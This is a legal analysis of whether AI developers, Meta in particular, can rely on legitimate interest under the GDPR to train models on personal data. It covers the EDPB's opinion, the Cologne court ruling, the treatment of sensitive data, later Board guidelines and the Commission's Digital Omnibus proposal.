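Even when a finished model is anonymous, its developer needs a legal basis for the personal data used to train it. Whether the developer can rely on legitimate interest instead of consent depends mainly on the test's necessity and balancing steps.

### Necessity, expectations and safeguards

Under the necessity step, the EDPB counts a less intrusive alternative only if it would serve the purpose just as effectively. This helps developers, who can usually argue that a model trained on less text would perform worse. But the alternatives also depend on whether the developer already has a relationship with the people whose data it uses. The EDPB cited a 2024 judgment of the EU Court of Justice about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. The Court said the association could have told its members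 in advance and asked whether they agreed. A social network can also ask its users first, but a company that scrapes other people's websites usually can't ask the people whose data it collects.

For the balancing test, suppose Marta wrote on her public Facebook page in 2016 that her brother Paulo was taking medication for depression. An authority would ask how private the information is, how many people the dataset covers, and what might happen to Marta and Paulo if a model repeated the post. It would also ask what they could reasonably expect. Under the GDPR, this depends on the time and context in which the company collected the data, so what Marta knows about AI today is not decisive. Paulo may not even know the post exists. The Board added that indiscriminate collection can make people feel watched and discourage them from speaking freely, which is a harm even if no model repeats what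 they wrote.

If people's interests seem to prevail in the balancing test, the developer can add safeguards. The Board's examples include replacing names and email addresses with invented ones, waiting between collecting a dataset and using it so that people have time to act, and deleting data on request even when the law does not require it. But under paragraph 97 of the opinion, measures that the GDPR already requires do not count. For example, a developer that removes phone numbers it does not need is only meeting its duty to collect no more data than necessary (data minimisation).

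This makes the list of safeguards less helpful to developers than it looks. Data minimisation is an open-ended duty, and the more measures an authority decides it requires, the fewer are left to count in the developer's favour when interests are balanced.

### Meta's revised plan

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI models on adults' public posts and comments and on their exchanges with its AI assistant. It said the Board's opinion had affirmed that its original approach met its legal obligations. Meta nevertheless changed that approach before training began.

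The DPC listed Meta's changes on 21 May. Meta had given users longer notice, made its objection form easier to use and kept it open for over a year. It had also updated its filters and its measures for removing identifying details, and revised its risk assessments. Under paragraph 97, the risk assessments cannot count as extra safeguards, because the DPC described them as documentation required under the GDPR. Notices to users are also partly a legal duty, although the Board accepts that an email campaign may go further than the law requires. The objection form is the change most likely to count as an extra safeguard.

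Under Article 21 GDPR, people who object must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons to continue. Meta offered an opt-out without these conditions. Barczentewicz, who defended Meta's plan, pointed out that this goes further than Article 21 requires and follows paragraph 102 of the opinion, where the Board listed an unconditional opt-out before processing as a possible safeguard.

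The privacy group noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 14 May and threatened to seek an injunction. In its announcement, which did not mention the opinion, noyb complained that Meta honoured objections only if people made them before the training started. In *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, warned users to object before the end of May to keep their past posts out of the training.

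Both sides are right about the opt-out. It is more generous than Article 21 in that nobody has to give a reason, but it sets a deadline, which Article 21 does not. The deadline matters because a company cannot easily remove a post from a trained model. It matters even more for models that Meta releases for download because, as noyb noted, Meta can hardly recall them.

noyb's other main argument concerned necessity. It proposed that Meta ask for consent, and estimated that if 10 per cent of users agreed, Meta would have enough text to learn European languages. It added that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had built better models without any access to social media data. Meta rejected noyb's arguments, as Foo (2025), in *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over data-use for AI training*, reported for Reuters.

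The tennis judgment supports noyb, because Meta can contact its users as easily as the association could contact its members. But noyb's argument also requires that a model trained only on consenting users' posts work just as well, and noyb offered no evidence that 10 per cent would be enough. Meta could test this by training one version on a tenth of the posts and comparing it with a version trained on all of them.

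Barczentewicz found it inconsistent to require consent from a company that can notify its users and offer them an opt-out, while letting scrapers that can do neither rely on legitimate interest. This is a good argument against treating Meta more harshly than a scraper overall. But it does not rebut the point about necessity, because being able to notify people also makes it practical to ask them.

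noyb calculated that damages of €500 for each of Meta's roughly 400 million monthly users in Europe would total about €200 billion. It also argued that if Meta had mixed European data with other data, a court that granted an injunction would require Meta to delete the whole model.

### The Cologne ruling

A German consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, was the first to go to court. On 12 May it asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training on its users' public posts. The court refused on 23 May, the day after the hearing. These were urgent interim proceedings, so Meta had to show only that the facts it relied on were more likely true than not.

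The judges drew on the Board's opinion at several points, including when they accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in offering an assistant that could answer questions, help plan a holiday and adapt to regional customs. On necessity, the association proposed that Meta use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's exchanges with its AI, and argued that Meta must justify every item of data. The court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. It reasoned that if legitimate interest can justify AI training at all, the conditions for relying on it cannot be impossible to meet.

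The court was stricter about what users could expect. Using the Board's factors, it found that they could expect AI training only on what they posted from 26 June 2024, the date Meta had first planned to start. Marta therefore could not have expected it in 2016. The Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet) had argued similarly in its *Letter to Meta Ireland and Facebook Norway* (2025) that people who shared data earlier could not have foreseen this use.

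Meta won on the older posts anyway, because users could object or make their posts private. The judges considered about six weeks enough time for users to decide, and they gave weight to the EU's stated aim of leading the world in trustworthy AI. In effect, they relied heavily on the opt-out to make up for users not having expected this use of their posts, even though it protects only people who read the notice, understand it and act in time.

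It also does not help Paulo. The HmbBfDI, in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), told users that an objection does not cover photos or posts about them on other people's accounts, and advised them to ask the account holder to object or delete the content. Barczentewicz wrote that Meta's opt-out was also open to non-users, but the court found that a third person is protected only if the account holder acts. Schools, clubs and companies could not object for their pages. The court accepted that people like Paulo could not prevent the use of their data, but considered the likely harm to them small. This was partly because Meta removed some identifying details and because a fact that appears only once in a huge dataset is unlikely to resurface.

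The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the ruling convincing and in line with the Board's opinion. Pesch (2025), a law professor in Erlangen-Nuremberg, called it a judicial failure in *AI hot mess*. Pesch spoke to two people who had attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side. They said the judges had suggested that Meta wait two or three months or train on only one of its platforms, and that the outcome was utterly unexpected. Judges may change their minds after a hearing, so their account proves little about the quality of the ruling.

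Pesch's criticism of the evidence is more serious. The court gave weight to the DPC's statement, which had appeared the night before the hearing and contained no legal reasoning. The DPC had listed improvements, chosen not to prohibit the training for the time being, and ordered Meta to report in October 2025 on whether the safeguards worked, but it had not declared the training lawful. Pesch also objected that the court never named Llama, Meta's downloadable model, in its judgment, and inferred that the judges did not understand what Meta was building. That inference goes too far, because the court recognised that an unforeseeable number of people would use the model and that it might reproduce personal data.

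The ruling also influenced the authorities. According to Pesch's sources, Hamburg's commissioner told the court that he would start an urgent procedure to stop Meta in Germany. He dropped the plan on 27 May, the day Meta began training, citing the ruling and the need for a consistent European position.

A Dutch foundation, SOMI, then asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein to halt the training. On 12 August 2025 the court dismissed the application because SOMI had known of the plan since April and waited too long. Neither case produced a final ruling on whether the training was lawful.

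### Health, politics and other sensitive subjects

The Board's opinion does not address special category data, such as the information about Paulo's depression in Marta's post. Article 9 GDPR bans the processing of such data, and legitimate interest is not among the exceptions. Under the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on mixed datasets, that one post could bring Meta's whole collection under the ban.

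The Cologne judges accepted that Meta's dataset would certainly contain such data. They applied the exception for data a person has "manifestly made public" to what users had revealed about themselves. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, they reasoned that the average user must know that anyone can view a public post and find it with a search engine. If Marta had written about her own depression, this exception would have covered it.

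The exception could not cover Paulo, who had published nothing. The Cologne court instead relied on a 2019 Court of Justice judgment on search engines, *GC and Others*. A search engine cannot check every page it indexes for sensitive content, so the Court of Justice held that the ban applies to it only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means after someone asks it to remove a result. The Cologne court concluded that the ban would likewise apply to Meta's training only once a person like Paulo asked Meta to remove his data. The judges were unsure enough to say they would consider referring the question to the Court of Justice in full proceedings.

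The lawyer Flemming Moos agreed with the aim of limiting Article 9 but thought the argument was on "thin ice". Moos (2025) also noted that the Schleswig court took a different view of Article 9, although it dismissed the case before it for lack of urgency. The comparison with search engines has one important weakness, which is that a search engine can remove a link within minutes, while removing a post from a model's training data may come too late. Paulo can ask Meta to remove a post only if he knows about it, and if he finds out after training, the model may already have absorbed it.

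Companies that scrape the web would find it even harder than Meta to comply with Article 9. They usually cannot tell whether the author of a forum comment was writing about themselves, and the Board has said that data is not "manifestly made public" just because anyone can access it. Without a solution like the Cologne court's, a strict reading of Article 9 would prohibit most large scraped datasets, even if the developer passed the balancing test.

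### The Board's later guidelines

In July 2026 the Board adopted a similar solution in its draft guidelines on web scraping, but with far more conditions. It accepted that the search-engine judgment can be relevant when a developer tries not to collect sensitive data but does so incidentally, and cannot reliably detect the data in advance. The developer's activity must also resemble a search engine's in relevant ways.

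The Cologne court made the ban depend on a request, but the Board expects the developer to act without one. The developer must filter out sensitive data before collection, delete any it finds afterwards, test whether such data can be extracted from the model, and keep monitoring the model's answers once people use it. It must also delete data on request if the person gives a plausible indication that it is sensitive. This protects Paulo much better, because he does not need to know about Marta's post. But the Board did not fully resolve the weakness in the comparison, since it acknowledged in the same draft that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. It therefore relies heavily on output filters, which do not help once someone has downloaded the model.

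The draft is also stricter about websites that refuse scraping. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated programs should not copy. In the 2024 opinion, the Board treated respecting these files as a possible safeguard, to the extent that the necessity step did not already require it. In the draft, the Board says developers should exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping as part of complying with data minimisation. If that becomes the settled reading, respecting robots.txt will be part of a legal duty, and under the rule in paragraph 97 a developer will no longer be able to count it as a safeguard in the balancing test. The Board repeated that rule in the draft, although DIGITALEUROPE had called it illogical.

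A site's policy also affects what its users can expect. In one of the Board's examples, a platform allows scraping and tells its users that it may happen, so they can reasonably expect AI developers to copy their posts. In another, the platform blocks scrapers and says it does not allow AI training, so its users cannot reasonably expect their posts to be copied. Not having a robots.txt file never counts as consent.

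The draft keeps the opt-out list from the opinion. To use it, people must tell the developer which accounts or pages are theirs, which gives more personal data to a company they want to avoid. They must also repeat this with every developer, including those they have never heard of. An opt-out list is therefore a weak substitute for another of the Board's recommendations, leaving out risky sources such as pages that require a login and sites used mainly by minors.

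The draft gives concrete examples, which companies had asked for. A developer that collects voice recordings from the web to build a voice generator, and takes no steps to protect the data or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A developer of a text model will generally pass the balancing test if it uses only freely accessible content that people have manifestly made public, respects copyright holders' objections, limits memorisation, restricts harmful outputs, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources. The second example is the closest the Board has come to approving a kind of training. It is hard to apply to a crawl of the whole web, however, because the developer would have to know that the people mentioned on each page had published the information themselves.

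The draft does not cover a company's use of data from its own service, so it does not affect the dispute over Meta's plan. The main guidance on such data is still the 2024 opinion and the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* on legitimate interest, which the Board adopted in final form on 10 November 2026. In the guidelines, the Board wrote that legitimate interest is neither a "last resort" nor a basis that companies should choose automatically because it seems less demanding. The first point contradicts the view that Meta had to try consent first. The guidelines have chapters on fraud prevention, direct marketing and network security, but none on AI training.

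### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed to settle several of these questions by changing the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, published in November 2025, would state that developers may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, unless people's interests override theirs or another law requires consent. A new exception, Article 9(2)(k), would let developers process special category data that remains in a dataset despite their efforts to avoid it. They would have to remove such data when they find it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's answers.

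The federation of German consumer organisations, Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, opposed the new exception. An expert report for the federation, *Gutachten „KI-Rechtsgrundlage“*, recommended deleting it but called for a separate legal rule on AI training. The report argued that the proposal adopted the Cologne court's logic, weakened the necessity requirement and left individuals unprotected. The comparison with Cologne is only partly fair, because the Commission would require developers to look for sensitive data without waiting for a request. In that respect the proposal is closer to the Board's July 2026 draft, which is still based on the existing Article 9.

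The Commission also wanted to specify in the definition of personal data that information is not personal for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the people concerned. In February 2026 the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers not to adopt this change. The change would make little difference to a company that scrapes posts with names in them, since it can identify many of the people who wrote them. It would matter more to a developer that buys a dataset from which someone else has removed the names.

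The safeguards the Commission attached to legitimate interest, including an unconditional right to object, may be the most important detail for Meta. Meta offered an opt-out voluntarily in 2025, and the Cologne court gave it great weight. If Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal, every AI developer that relies on legitimate interest will have to offer an opt-out, and under the Board's rule it will no longer count as an additional safeguard.
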